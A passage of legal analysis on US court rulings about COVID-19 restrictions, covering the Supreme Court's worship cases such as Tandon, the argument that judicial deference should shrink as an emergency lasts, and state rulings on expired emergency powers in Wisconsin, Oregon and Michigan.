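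Vladeck's word "hypothetical" is too strong. Gorsuch cited news reports that Cuomo and the city's mayor both expected all five boroughs to turn orange soon. New York also did not argue that the case was over. These were good reasons to keep the case open, but weaker reasons to rush an important constitutional ruling when the appeals court had scheduled a full hearing for 18 December.

### What California could and could not close

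Eight days after the New York ruling, the Court told a lower court in California to reconsider that state's limits in light of it. Vladeck finds this odd, since Kavanaugh and Roberts had both just written that New York's caps were harsher than California's earlier ones. California responded with much more evidence, including detailed testimony from epidemiologists.

At that point, the state banned all indoor worship in the worst-hit areas, which covered most of California. Churches could meet outdoors with no limit on attendance. Most shops could open at 25% of capacity and some other businesses at 50% or more. California said it treated worship differently because services bring many people from different households close together for a long time, and the people sing.

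On 5 February 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to block California's ban on indoor worship, but left in place a 25% capacity cap and a ban on singing and chanting. There was no majority opinion. Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, compared worship with shops, hair salons, buses and train stations, and addressed each of California's reasons. He wrote that hairdressers touch their customers, that people are free to linger in shopping malls, and that the state could limit the length of services if they lasted too long. He accepted that singing was risky, but said California appeared to have exempted film and television studios from its singing ban, and asked why a single masked cantor behind a plexiglass screen was too dangerous.

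Justice Elena Kagan's dissent compared worship with political meetings, lectures, plays, films, restaurants and bars. California had forced all of them outdoors on the same terms. An epidemiologist had testified for the state that shoppers stay for less time and keep farther apart than worshippers, so they are less likely to take in enough virus to fall ill. He also said that film studios tested their employees up to three times a week, which a church could not do with its congregation. In Kagan's view, the Court was making California treat worship like hardware stores and better than political meetings, which the First Amendment also protects.

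Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh blocked fewer of California's restrictions than Gorsuch wanted. Roberts accepted the state's judgment about singing, but he wrote that a limit of zero people in even "the most cavernous cathedral" did not look like an exercise of expertise. Barrett, joined by Kavanaugh, agreed with most of Gorsuch's reasoning but said the churches had not proved that anyone else was allowed to sing indoors. Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to block all the restrictions. Alito mostly agreed with them, but he would have given the state 30 days to prove that it needed the cap and the singing ban.

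Nobody explained why the 25% cap survived. The simplest explanation is that most shops in the same areas had the same cap, but that doesn't account for the businesses allowed to fill half their space. Kagan complained that officials now had to guess which restrictions the Court would strike down, and whether evidence would make any difference. Three weeks later, in *Gateway City Church v. Newsom* (2021), the Supreme Court exempted worship from a county's ban on indoor gatherings and said that its earlier ruling "clearly dictated" the outcome. Unlike the earlier limits, this ban covered all indoor gatherings and did not mention worship, so Kagan's complaint seems justified.

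### *Tandon*'s four rules

The Court finally stated its rules in April 2021. California did not let people from more than three households gather in a private home for any purpose. Among the plaintiffs were two people who had held Bible studies for eight to twelve guests before the pandemic. On 9 April the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the limit for their religious gatherings, by 5–4, and the majority laid down four rules:

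1. If an order treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise, strict scrutiny applies. It is no defence that the government treats other comparable activities just as badly, or worse.
2. Judges decide whether two activities are comparable by looking at the interest the government says it is protecting. They compare the risks, and ignore people's reasons for gathering.
3. The government must prove that its order passes strict scrutiny. If it lets other activities go ahead with precautions, it must show that the religious activity is more dangerous even with the same precautions.
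4. If the government withdraws or changes the order during the lawsuit, the case does not necessarily end. The people suing can still get emergency relief while officials remain likely to bring the limit back.

The fourth rule mattered in *Tandon* itself. On the day the Court received the application, California announced that it would lift the limit on 15 April. The Court blocked the limit anyway, six days before it was due to end.

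These rules are a little narrower than Kavanaugh's version in the Nevada case. He would have required a state to justify leaving religion out of any favoured class. Under *Tandon*, the favoured activity must also be comparable to the religious one. This difference matters less the more readily judges find activities comparable, and the *Tandon* majority did so very readily. It compared a prayer meeting in a living room with hair salons, shops, cinemas, indoor restaurants and private suites at sports events, all of which could bring together more than three households.

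Kagan thought the obvious comparison was with other gatherings in homes, which California limited in the same way. She wrote that the First Amendment doesn't require a state to treat "apples and watermelons" alike. She also said the majority got the record wrong when it claimed that the appeals court had not found the businesses any safer than a prayer meeting at home. She listed three findings the appeals court had relied on: people at social gatherings talk for longer, private houses are smaller and worse ventilated, and guests are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance. The trial judge had based these findings on expert testimony that the plaintiffs did not contest.

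Kagan was right about the record, and the majority did not answer her. The majority's argument under its third rule was better. The appeals court had said that the precautions used in shops might not "translate readily" to a private home, but California had not explained why a dozen people from four households couldn't meet safely with masks and open windows. The state might have had a good explanation, such as that nobody can check whether people are wearing masks in a private living room.

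Under the third rule, the state must prove that its order passes strict scrutiny, but it is less clear who must first prove that two activities are comparable. Parmet argues that the people suing should have to, because comparability is what entitles them to strict scrutiny. She reads the majority as implicitly putting this burden on the state too.

### One cap and two comparisons

Suppose a state caps worship at 25% of capacity, closes theatres, and lets shops open with masks but no cap. A church with 400 seats wants to admit 200 people and sues. The result depends almost entirely on whether the court compares the church with the theatres or with the shops.

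| Activity compared with worship | How the state treats it | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatres | Worse than worship (closed) | Rational basis review | The church loses |
| Shops | Better than worship (no cap) | Strict scrutiny | The church probably wins |
| Shops, if the state caps them at 25% too | The same as worship | Rational basis review | The church loses, unless it finds another activity that does better |

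A judge who follows Sotomayor and Kagan compares the church with the theatres, because a service is much more like a play than like a shopping trip. Under *Tandon*'s first rule, the theatres don't matter, because the church needs only one comparable activity that the state treats better. Its lawyers will point to the shops, and the state must then argue that shops are not comparable.

That argument is hard to settle because judges can measure risk in more than one way. Suppose a shop is open for 12 hours and always has 100 customers inside, each of whom stays for 20 minutes. Its 3,600 daily visits add up to 1,200 hours spent indoors with other people, while a one-hour service for 100 people adds up to 100 hours. Each worshipper runs a greater risk than each shopper, since she stays three times as long and may sing, but the shop could still cause more infections in a day than the church. California's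 expert was talking about the risk to one person on one visit. The New York majority, which referred to hundreds of shoppers on a given day, seems to have had something closer to the daily total in mind. *Tandon*'s second rule requires judges to compare risks but doesn't specify which measure to use.

The state can put the same cap on shops, raise the limit for churches, or try to prove that 200 masked and spaced worshippers are more dangerous than the shoppers it allows. To prove that, it would need good evidence about how long people stay and how loudly they talk, and it would have to explain why it couldn't shorten the service and ban singing instead.

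### Why compare worship with the best-treated activity?

Kavanaugh had a good argument for comparing worship only with the secular activities that are treated better. A government can nearly always find something secular that it treats as badly as worship. Nevada also limited cinema audiences to 50 people, and if that were a complete defence, the state could have kept churches at 50 indefinitely while opening every place it favoured. Kavanaugh's rule requires officials to justify the exemptions, which often go to whoever has money or influence. Gorsuch cited the casinos in Nevada and the film studios in California.

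The rule also applies to judgments on which health officials have no special expertise. When New York called acupuncture essential and worship non-essential, it was deciding what people can do without, not how the virus spreads. A judge might accept everything an epidemiologist says about crowds and still refuse to defer on what is essential, particularly when the Constitution explicitly protects religious exercise.

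A state can still act firmly under the equal-treatment test. Kavanaugh wrote in the Nevada case that limits on worship may be very strict if the same limits apply to secular organizations. In principle, a state can close everything that poses a certain level of risk, including churches.

### Exemptions that no state can avoid

Parmet doubts that last point, because no state can close everything. People need hospitals and food, and nurses need buses to get to work. Early in an epidemic, a hospital may well be more dangerous than a church. *Tandon*'s second rule bars courts from considering why people gather, so a judge could treat the open hospital as comparable to a church and apply strict scrutiny to the state's limits on worship. Parmet calls this the comparability trap.

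No majority in these cases compared worship with a hospital, and it is hard to imagine five justices doing so, but nothing in the four rules obviously prevents it. A state could argue under strict scrutiny that closing hospitals would kill people. The third rule, though, depends on whether worship is more dangerous with the same precautions, and the good a hospital does is irrelevant to that.

Parmet discusses a proposal by Caroline Corbin, another law professor, that judges weigh how essential an activity is as well as how dangerous it is. Officials could then exempt hospitals without having to exempt worship too. But they could also rank worship below other activities again, which the majority was trying to prevent. A possible compromise is to exempt only what keeps people alive, such as medical care and food, and treat everything else by risk alone. The Court has not adopted such a rule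 in the pandemic cases, and New York's list shows how quickly the "essential" category can grow.

An exemption also counts against the state twice, first by triggering strict scrutiny and then as evidence that the state had a less restrictive option, since it evidently thought masks and spacing were enough somewhere else. Once a judge finds two activities comparable, the state has more or less lost, so it matters a great deal how judges compare them. Parmet's most damaging criticism is that the majority relied on intuition. The majority cited no health evidence that visiting an acupuncturist is as risky as attending a service. Gorsuch wrote in February 2021 that judges are not scientists but may not "abandon the field" when officials arrive with experts. That is a good reason for judges to test the experts' evidence, but in *Tandon* the majority mostly ignored it.

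Vladeck is more worried about the theory's effect on *Smith*. Nearly every general law has exceptions, such as the exemption from speed limits for ambulances on a call. If one comparable exception triggers strict scrutiny, *Smith* protects very few laws. Vladeck also objects that the justices made this change through emergency applications, because the unsigned orders that followed the New York ruling left lower courts to work out how far it went.

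The Court returned to exemptions in June 2021, this time after full briefing and argument, and ruled unanimously in *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* for a Catholic foster-care agency that would not place children with same-sex couples. Philadelphia's standard contract let the city grant exceptions to its anti-discrimination rule as it saw fit. Roberts held that this power alone meant the rule was not general, even though the city had no plans to use it. According to Parmet, his opinion never cited the pandemic cases. She worries about its effect on emergency statutes, most of which give officials wide discretion over whom to restrict. A believer could argue that this discretion alone triggers strict scrutiny. Parmet thinks courts should confine the ruling to contracts like Philadelphia's, because otherwise no agency could choose its enforcement priorities.

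Signs soon emerged that the majority would not apply the theory as broadly as possible. Maine's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for health workers, much like Newark's rule on beards, allowed medical exemptions but not religious ones. On 29 October 2021 the Court refused to block the requirement. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have applied strict scrutiny. Barrett and Kavanaugh, who had been in the *Tandon* majority, said the Court should not use its discretion to take up the case without full briefing and argument.

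The test also doesn't help people whose complaint isn't about religion. In the Nevada case, Kavanaugh wrote that courts should be "extremely deferential" when one business complains that another got better treatment. Business owners were among the original plaintiffs in *Tandon*, but the Supreme Court's order covered only religious gatherings. During the six days before California's limit ended, the order let the two Bible-study hosts invite a fourth household to pray with them, but not to join a book club.

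## The argument that deference should shrink with time

The equal-treatment test doesn't help a hairdresser or a book club. The argument that courts owe officials less deference the longer an emergency lasts would cover them too, because it doesn't depend on religion or on which businesses a governor leaves open. Several judges made versions of this argument in 2020 and 2021, but they meant rather different things by it. Chief Justice Roberts's reasons for saying that deference "has its limits" had nothing to do with time, though the remark sounds similar.

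### Blunt rules at the outset

An early version of this argument came from Texas. In *Orders Pronounced May 5, 2020*, the Supreme Court of Texas turned away a hair salon, a gym and others who objected to local restrictions, because they should have gone to a trial court first. Four of the nine justices agreed, but Justice James Blacklock added a warning on their behalf in *In re Salon a La Mode*. He wrote that perhaps nobody had known enough in March to second-guess the worst-case projections, but that as people learned more about the virus and about narrower ways to fight it, "continued burdens on constitutional liberties may not survive judicial scrutiny".

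Blacklock tied this warning to knowledge and set no timetable. He also thought a government should have to show that its measures were absolutely necessary and that nothing milder would work. He suggested strict scrutiny or a similarly rigorous test, but didn't explain why a salon should get a test that courts normally keep for the most protected rights. The two parts of his opinion don't fit together very well, because if a city must prove necessity seven weeks into a shutdown, little early deference is left to withdraw. A later opinion in the Supreme Court of Texas nevertheless relied on his concurrence to argue against suspending the stricter tests.

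Justice Alito gave the argument its best-known form in July 2020, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's refusal to lift Nevada's 50-person limit on worship. He wrote that officials are short of time, information and expertise at the start of an emergency, and enforcers may be unable to apply fine distinctions, so courts may have to tolerate "very blunt rules". But he said a governor can't disregard the Constitution "for as long as the medical problem persists", and courts should expect rules that take more account of people's rights as states gain evidence and time to use it. Governor Sisolak had issued the limit eleven weeks after declaring an emergency, and the Court ruled four months after the declaration.

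Alito makes a good point about enforcement. A flat limit of 50 is crude, but an official can check it by counting people. By July, Nevada was already applying half-capacity limits to gyms and bowling alleys, so it could hardly claim that a percentage limit was too difficult to enforce at churches.

The "outset" he had in mind was short, though. On 29 May he and Justices Thomas, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh had voted to block California's attendance cap. By Gorsuch's count, the virus had then been in the country "in earnest" for three months. If these four justices ever accepted a grace period for limits on worship, they thought it was over by then.

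### Gorsuch's expired rationale

In November 2020, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked New York's caps on attendance at worship services. Justice Gorsuch read Roberts's concurrence in the first *South Bay* case as deferring to officials early on because the emergency was new and people knew little about the disease. With a second calendar year of the pandemic approaching, Gorsuch wrote, that rationale had "expired according to its own terms".

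Roberts hadn't written any such terms. In the U.S. Supreme Court's May ruling, he had prefaced his remark that there was no cure or vaccine with "at this time", which is about the closest he came to setting a time limit. Even if those words set a condition, it is doubtful that it had been met. Kavanaugh, who voted with Gorsuch in the New York case, wrote that things might get worse in much of the country until vaccines were readily available. Justice Breyer, in his dissent, quoted Roberts's May concurrence as good guidance for November. Roberts didn't say that his reasoning had lapsed, and he was still reluctant to override health officials "in the midst of a deadly pandemic".

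Gorsuch didn't need to argue that the reason for deference had expired. A paragraph later in his Supreme Court concurrence, he called Roberts's opinion "mistaken from the start". If he was right, courts should not have deferred even in May, and the time that had passed since then is irrelevant.

He made a better argument about time in February 2021, in the second *South Bay* case. He expected California to defend its ban on indoor worship as temporary because vaccinations had begun. But the "temporary" ban, he wrote, had been in place since August and had applied routinely since March, and officials kept adopting new benchmarks that made the end seem near. It was too late for the state to plead "temporary exigency", if it ever could. When officials have wrongly predicted several times that a restriction will soon end, a judge has good reason to discount their next prediction.

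Roberts's line, "Deference, though broad, has its limits," comes from the same U.S. Supreme Court ruling. He first repeated that judges owe significant deference to accountable officials with public health expertise. He then answered Justice Kagan's complaint that unelected judges were overruling those officials. The Constitution also entrusts people's rights to judges, he wrote, and does so because they have life tenure. He didn't mention how long the emergency had lasted, and his objection to a limit of zero indoor worshippers would have been just as strong in the first month.

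In December 2021, in *Dr. A v. Hochul*, the Court refused to block a vaccine requirement for New York's health workers that had a medical exemption but no religious one. Gorsuch (2021) wrote that the Court had at first let states close houses of worship while casinos stayed open, but that "as days gave way to weeks and weeks to months", it came to recognize that the Constitution still applied. He compared this change with two cases about Jehovah's Witnesses. In 1940 the Court let a Pennsylvania school expel two children who refused to salute the flag, and in 1943 it overruled that decision.

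The comparison fits the duration argument badly. The United States was not yet at war in 1940 and was in the middle of one in 1943, so the Court gave dissenters more protection after the emergency had grown worse. Gorsuch was describing a mistake that the Court corrected, whereas Alito had described deference that was proper at first and later stopped being proper. Gorsuch ended by quoting Justice Harlan, the author of *Jacobson*, who wrote in 1901 that whether to obey the Constitution doesn't depend on the circumstances of a crisis. A judge who takes that literally can't relax constitutional rules even in the first month of an emergency.

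Some practising lawyers give an account much like Gorsuch's. In *Lessons From Justices' Evolving Approach To COVID Rulings*, Shapiro and Moccia (2022) write that the Court grew less tolerant as the pandemic "dragged on" and ways of limiting infection improved. Of these two developments, only the improvement gives a judge a reason to expect a milder rule.

### Six months in Pennsylvania

The fullest judicial statement of the argument is a trial court's decision in *County of Butler v. Wolf* (2020). In spring 2020 Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania closed every business that his staff did not class as "life-sustaining" and told residents to stay at home. In July he limited gatherings to 25 people indoors and 250 outdoors. Several businesses and politicians sued. Judge William Stickman heard eighteen witnesses and ruled on 14 September that all these measures were unconstitutional.

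The state had asked for the very lenient standard that some judges found in *Jacobson*. Stickman refused to apply it, partly because the restrictions had no clear end. Courts may defer in the rush of an emergency, he wrote, "but that deference cannot go on forever". Officials had first defended the restrictions as a way to "flatten the curve" and keep hospitals from overflowing. By September they aimed to prevent new cases altogether, an effort that could continue indefinitely. Wolf had suspended the stay-at-home and closure orders but could bring them back at any time. One of his deputy chiefs of staff talked about a "new normal" and could not say when, or whether, all the restrictions would be lifted.

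Stickman also argued that a governor who rules by order needs an independent check, but that argument applies from the first day of an emergency. He drew his point about duration from Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck, who had used the lack of an end date to argue against relaxing the usual tests at all. Stickman used it to argue for returning to those tests after half a year.

The trial revealed facts that no judge could have had in March. The team that decided which businesses were life-sustaining included nobody with a medical background. The state's planning groups met hundreds of times, never in public, and kept no minutes. In about two weeks, 42,380 businesses asked for waivers, and officials granted 6,124. That is roughly what one would expect from a list written in a few days, but after six months a judge could fairly ask why the state still reserved the right to use it.

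In May another federal judge in Pennsylvania had upheld Wolf's orders under the lenient standard. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Rules Pennsylvania Lockdown and Business Closure Orders Violate US Constitution* reports that Stickman attributed the difference to the longer duration and the fuller record. That can't be the whole explanation, because only two weeks before his ruling, when the emergency had lasted almost as long, a judge on the other side of the state had dismissed due process claims against some of the same orders (Reed Smith 2020).

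The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit set aside Stickman's judgment in *County of Butler v. Governor of Pennsylvania* (2021), holding that there was nothing left to decide, and did not say whether he had been right. By then doctors had treatments, more than 60 percent of Pennsylvanians had received a vaccine, the orders had expired, and the governor could no longer issue new ones alone. The plaintiffs had sued in May 2020, and the appeals court heard argument in July 2021. If a judge waits for a full record before withdrawing deference, the orders may lapse before an appeals court can say whether he was right.

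### The argument step by step

Nobody set out the whole argument in one place, but between them these judges relied on something like this:

1. Courts defer early in an emergency because officials have to act in haste and know very little.
2. Both of these problems ease as the months go by.
3. The burdens on people's rights add up.
4. Legislatures get time to meet and decide for themselves.
5. Courts should therefore demand a closer fit between a rule and the risk it addresses.

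Roberts had relied on officials' accountability and expertise as reasons to defer, in addition to haste and ignorance. Kavanaugh agreed in the New York case. Although he voted to block the caps, he wrote in the same opinion that federal judges must give "substantial deference" to state and local authorities about how to balance competing policies. So even if the rest of the argument is sound, it supports reducing deference but not eliminating it.

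### What officials learn, and what they still have to rush

Officials did know much more after a few months, partly from watching one another. Fifty states had tried different rules, so a judge could ask why one state needed a restriction that the others did without. Gorsuch made such a comparison in February 2021, citing a brief which said that no other state banned all indoor worship. In *Dr. A* he observed that nearly every other state managed without forcing religious objectors to take the vaccine, and that New York itself had relied on unvaccinated staff for most of the year since vaccines reached its health workers. Nobody could have made these comparisons in March 2020, though they prove less than they seem to, because a state may have worse hospitals or a worse outbreak than its neighbours.

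More knowledge doesn't always help the people who sue. In the New York case, Breyer's dissent said experts had learned by November that the virus spreads through droplets when people talk, sing, cough or breathe near each other, and that the risk is greatest in prolonged close contact indoors. Those conditions are more typical of a church service than a shopping trip. Kagan made the same point about California in February 2021, calling the state's findings on indoor gatherings "essentially undisputed". Alito had asked states to use the evidence as it came in, and California had done so in comparing the risks of shops and religious services.

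Kagan also raised a harder problem, that judges "do not know what scientists and public health experts do". She wrote that she couldn't imagine any of her colleagues had studied the research on how the virus spreads. In spring 2020 nobody knew much, so a judge's guess was perhaps not far worse than a health officer's. By February 2021 the experts had learned a lot that judges hadn't, so if courts defer because officials know more, the case for deference had become stronger.

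The best answer is that experts can explain what they know. Officials need deference when they have to act without full proof. Once they have the proof, they can show it to the court, and the judge can rule on the evidence instead of simply trusting them. But this only works if judges look at the evidence, and Kagan complained that the majority had replaced the experts' conclusions with its own.

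The need to act quickly can return after it has eased. Breyer wrote during a second surge, when New York's average had risen from about 700 new cases a day at the end of the summer to more than 4,800, and the national daily count was the highest so far. He listed the conditions that call for deference: an immediate need to act, limited information, difficulty in making exceptions, and rapidly changing circumstances. At least two of these, urgency and rapid change, were clearly present in November, although most people associate the list with March.

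The surge that Breyer cited explains why officials had to move fast in October, but it doesn't excuse a bad rule. New York had a quiet summer in which to plan for the autumn. Its red-zone rule already included a percentage limit, so the state could have dropped the flat cap of 10, which was the same for a cathedral as for a storefront chapel.

New variants are a better reply to the duration argument, because they bring back real ignorance. When the appeal judges closed the Pennsylvania case in August 2021, Judge Kent Jordan noted growing concern about the Delta variant and warned that "the unexpected may yet occur". The omicron surge came in late 2021 and early 2022, nearly two years into the pandemic (Fortune, 2023). Officials had to find out again how well the vaccines worked, but they still knew broadly how the virus spread from person to person. A court could defer to them on vaccine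 effectiveness and ask for evidence on transmission, however long the emergency had lasted.

### A long emergency can stay dangerous

The virus was killing Californians much faster when the Court blocked the state's indoor ban in February 2021 than when it left the state's cap in place in May 2020. By the time of the May decision, the virus had killed thousands of people in the state and more than 100,000 in the country. By the February decision, the state's hospitals were almost full, and according to Kagan more than 3,500 Californians had died in the previous week. She used this to distinguish the New York case, which the Court had decided while that state was easing its restrictions.

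This doesn't defeat the duration argument, but it shows where it applies. Under strict scrutiny, the danger is a reason for strict rules because it bears on whether the state has a compelling interest, which hardly anyone disputed. Time matters to whether the rule is narrowly tailored, because ignorance excuses a crude rule only until officials have had time to learn. In February 2021, California had as good a reason to act as ever, but less excuse for setting the limit on indoor worship at zero.

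The vaccine made late restrictions more valuable in one respect. A rule that prevented an infection in April 2020 might only have delayed it until June, but a rule that prevented one in December might have protected the person until they could get a vaccine, which could then prevent the infection or make it much milder. California therefore had some reason to ask for patience when the end seemed near. Gorsuch replied that people had heard this before, which is a reason to check the state's timetable but doesn't show that it was wrong.

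### Burdens that add up

Gorsuch wrote in February 2021 that the crisis hovered over a second Lent, a second Passover and a second Ramadan. A year without indoor worship seems obviously worse than a month, but the benefits of a restriction add up too. Duration makes a restriction harder to justify only if the later weeks do more harm or less good than the earlier ones. If closing a hall for one week costs its owner $5,000 and prevents ten infections, closing it for thirty weeks at the same rate costs $150,000 and prevents three hundred, which is still $500 per infection.

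Emergency restrictions often do more harm the longer they last. A closed business can live on its savings for a while before it fails. A person who misses one funeral suffers a loss, but a congregation that can't meet for a year may break up. These harms fall on particular people, and a court can hear evidence about them.

In worship cases, the premise also conflicts with the Court's reasoning about harm. The majority in the New York case quoted an older ruling that the loss of First Amendment freedoms, "for even minimal periods of time", is irreparable injury. On that view, a church can win an injunction over the first lost Sunday, without waiting for its losses to accumulate.

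Mariner worries that in a long emergency the exceptions can become the rule, so that rights stay weaker after the danger has passed. That is a good reason for courts to return to their usual tests if they have relaxed them, but an even better reason not to relax them in the first place.

### When legislatures have time to act

A governor has to act alone in the first weeks of an emergency because no legislature can hold hearings and pass a statute fast enough, but months later it can. Judge Stickman stressed that Governor Wolf had imposed his measures outside the normal legislative process, with little input from elected representatives.

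Pennsylvania's legislature had time to act but couldn't end the emergency without the governor's signature. It voted to end it in 2020, but on 1 July the state's supreme court held that the vote had no effect unless the governor signed it. The legislature succeeded only in 2021, after voters had amended the state constitution. Legislatures elsewhere also had time, but mostly didn't act. Gorsuch complained in 2023 that state legislatures and Congress "too often fell silent", according to Reason's *Gorsuch Condemns 'Breathtaking' COVID Emergency Powers That Crushed Civil Liberties*. A judge can't easily tell whether legislators were silent because they were content with the governor's orders, too divided to vote, or glad to let someone else take the blame.

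Statutes must also comply with the Constitution. If California's legislature had passed a statute banning indoor worship, the churches could have brought the same case under the same test. So this premise gives courts a reason to ask whether a governor still has the authority to act alone, but it does little to show that rules must fit the risks more closely.

### More evidence, a harder test or a final date

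People who say that deference should shrink with time may mean that judges should ask for better evidence, apply a stricter legal test, or end the power on a certain date. The judges' reasons support asking for better evidence fairly well, but hardly support the other two.

Even some critics of the Court's rulings accept the demand for evidence. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy who studied the cases that challengers won, thinks judges went much too far in several of them. But in Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*, she says that as an emergency "wears on", it is reasonable to require a clear and sound basis for orders that burden liberty. Officials should be able to say, for example, why a service is riskier than a shop. In the second *South Bay* case, a careful judge could have accepted California's evidence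 that services were riskier than shopping and still rejected the ban, because nobody had explained why a few people couldn't pray in a very large church. The Court reached nearly that result, but didn't give that reason.

The passage of time does not make the legal test stricter. A banquet-hall owner who challenges a 50-person limit in April gets rational basis review and loses. By November scientists know far more about ventilation, but renting out a hall is still not a specially protected right, so the same test applies. That test seldom requires the state to produce evidence, so she gains very little when a judge becomes readier to ask for it. A church or a group of protesters would gain much more, because the tests that protect them already require the state to justify itself. The duration argument therefore helps business owners such as hairdressers less than it first appears to, and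 mostly helps people who have a strong claim to begin with.

The argument seemed to matter more in Pennsylvania because Stickman was choosing between the suspension reading of *Jacobson* and ordinary review. A judge who follows the suspension reading in March changes tests by returning to ordinary review in September, while a judge who has applied ordinary review all along has no change to make. Tyler (2023) compares several models of how courts might behave in emergencies and argues for "business as usual", under which courts don't have to decide when the special period ends. She concedes in *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* that American courts have more often let governments do in a crisis what they could not do in peacetime.

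None of these judges proposed a date on which the power to restrict would lapse. Alito came closest in February 2021, when he would have given California 30 days to produce proof, but the state could have kept its rules if it met that deadline. Gorsuch used the language of expiry again at the end of 2022, in a dissent about orders that let the government turn away migrants on public-health grounds. Law & Crime quotes his description of "emergency decrees that have outlived their shelf life", and The Washington Times (2023) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals, joined him. But he considered the orders out of date because their health justification had lapsed, which the states defending them did not seriously dispute, rather than because of how long they had been in force.

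If courts had ended emergency powers six months after March 2020, governors would have lost them in September, two months before the country was recording more new cases a day than ever before. A legislature may still have good reasons to put an end date in a statute, such as making a governor ask for the power again. But those reasons are about who should decide, and they would be just as good if nobody had learned anything about the virus in the meantime.

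## Orders that outlasted the authority behind them

The duration argument gives a hairdresser or a banquet-hall owner little help in court, but either can win outright if the legal authority behind an order has expired. Many emergency statutes limit a declared emergency to a set number of days unless the legislature extends it. The governor's power ends at that deadline, even if the virus is spreading faster than ever and all the restrictions make sense. Deference to health officials matters little in these cases because interpreting a statute is the judge's job.

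These rulings also apply more broadly than worship cases such as *Tandon*, which lifted limits on religious gatherings but not on secular ones such as book clubs. If a court finds that the emergency has lapsed, every order that depends on it lapses for everyone.

### Wisconsin's stay-at-home order

The first big ruling of this kind was more about procedure than time. On 12 March 2020 Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers declared a public health emergency, which under state law could last 60 days unless the legislature extended it. On 24 March his health secretary, Andrea Palm, told residents to stay at home, and on 16 April she issued a further order, Emergency Order 28. She relied on a statute that gave the health department its own powers to control disease, rather than on the governor's declaration.

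The legislature sued, arguing that an order covering the whole state was a "rule", which an agency can make only by following a set procedure (with a faster version for emergencies). It also argued that the department had no power to confine everyone or close all non-essential businesses. Palm answered that she had issued an order, not a rule.

In a brief of 30 April, the Wisconsin Legislature (2020) argued that the department could easily have prepared a proper rule during the governor's 60-day emergency, when the governor could act at once because the rulemaking procedure didn't bind him. This resembles Justice Alito's argument that haste excuses blunt rules only at the outset. But Alito left judges to estimate how long the excuse lasts, whereas the legislature could point to the 60-day limit in the statute.

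On 13 May, two days after the governor's 60-day emergency ended, the state supreme court ruled for the legislature by 4–3. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Council (2020), the majority reasoned that Order 28 was a rule because it applied to "all persons in Wisconsin". The ruling took effect immediately for everything except school closures, although the legislature had suggested a delay so that the department could write a replacement. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020), Wisconsin became the only state where a court decision ended a stay-at-home order. The decision did not rest on any constitutional claim.

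*Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* is poor evidence that judges lost patience as the months passed, because on the majority's reasoning the order was invalid from its first day. Palm made the same mistake in October 2020, when she capped indoor public gatherings at 25 percent of capacity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later held that this order was also an invalid rule.

### Two statutes in Oregon and two in Michigan

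Oregon and Michigan each had one emergency statute with a 28-day limit and another with no time limit. Both governors relied on both of their state's statutes, but only Oregon's governor won in court.

Governor Kate Brown of Oregon declared an emergency on 8 March 2020 under the state's general emergency law, which sets no time limit. In several of her orders, she then cited a separate public health emergency law with a 28-day limit, according to the East Oregonian's *Plaintiffs say Oregon governor's COVID-19 orders have expired*. Elkhorn Baptist Church and several other churches argued that the limit applied to her orders, which would have made them expire in early April. A trial judge agreed in May and blocked the orders.

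Brown replied that she had declared the emergency under the general law and had only used powers described in the other. In June the Oregon Supreme Court agreed, holding in *Elkhorn Baptist Church v. Brown* (Justia) that the trial judge's reading was inconsistent with both the statute's text and the legislature's intent. Under the general law, an emergency continues until the governor or the legislature ends it.

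The ruling leaves the 28-day deadline with little effect, since a governor who can use health powers under either law has no obvious reason to choose the one with a deadline. But the churches were asking a court to end an emergency that Oregon's legislators, who had written both laws, could end themselves at any time.

In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on two emergency statutes. A 1976 statute required the governor to end an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature approved an extension. A 1945 statute let the governor issue orders until she declared the emergency over. Whitmer asked the legislature for 70 more days, and it gave her until 30 April. On that day she ended and then redeclared the emergency under the 1976 statute, and announced that the emergency under the 1945 statute was still in force.

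The plaintiffs were medical providers whom Governor Whitmer had barred from performing non-essential procedures, and a patient who had been due for a knee replacement. A federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the state's law. In *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2 October 2020), all seven justices held that Whitmer had no authority under the 1976 statute after 30 April. She could declare a given emergency only once, because if she could end it and immediately declare it again, the legislature's refusal to extend it would have had no effect.

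The justices split 4–3 on the 1945 statute, and the majority struck it down because it handed the legislature's power to the governor. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the broader and longer-lasting a delegated power is, the more precisely the legislature must explain how to use it. The statute covered almost any measure to protect life and property, had no end date, and required only that orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". He thought those words gave the governor no real guidance.

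Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, dissenting on this point, thought the standards were as precise as the subject allowed. Her argument is good, because legislators in 1945 could hardly have listed what a governor would need in a pandemic 75 years later. But they could have set a date by which the governor had to seek the legislature's approval to continue, as their successors did in 1976.

This constitutional ruling concerned the division of power within the state government, not individual rights. Markman objected to a power with no end date, and that objection would have been as valid in the first week of the emergency as in the seventh month. He rejected the medical providers' argument that an emergency is short-lived by definition, finding it unconvincing on the statute's text. The timing of the case still mattered greatly in practice. In March and April the 1976 statute supported Whitmer's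 orders by itself, so the weakness of the 1945 statute mattered only after the 28-day period and the extension had run out.

### New declarations in Wisconsin and a new clock in Kentucky

Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers's first COVID-19 emergency ended on 11 May 2020. He declared another on 30 July and kept declaring new ones into 2021. A statewide mask requirement depended on these later emergencies. WPR's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down statewide mask mandate* reports that the legislature had not extended any of them. State senator Wanggaard (2021) counted 245 consecutive days of emergency in *Statement on supreme court ruling on Fabick v. Evers*.

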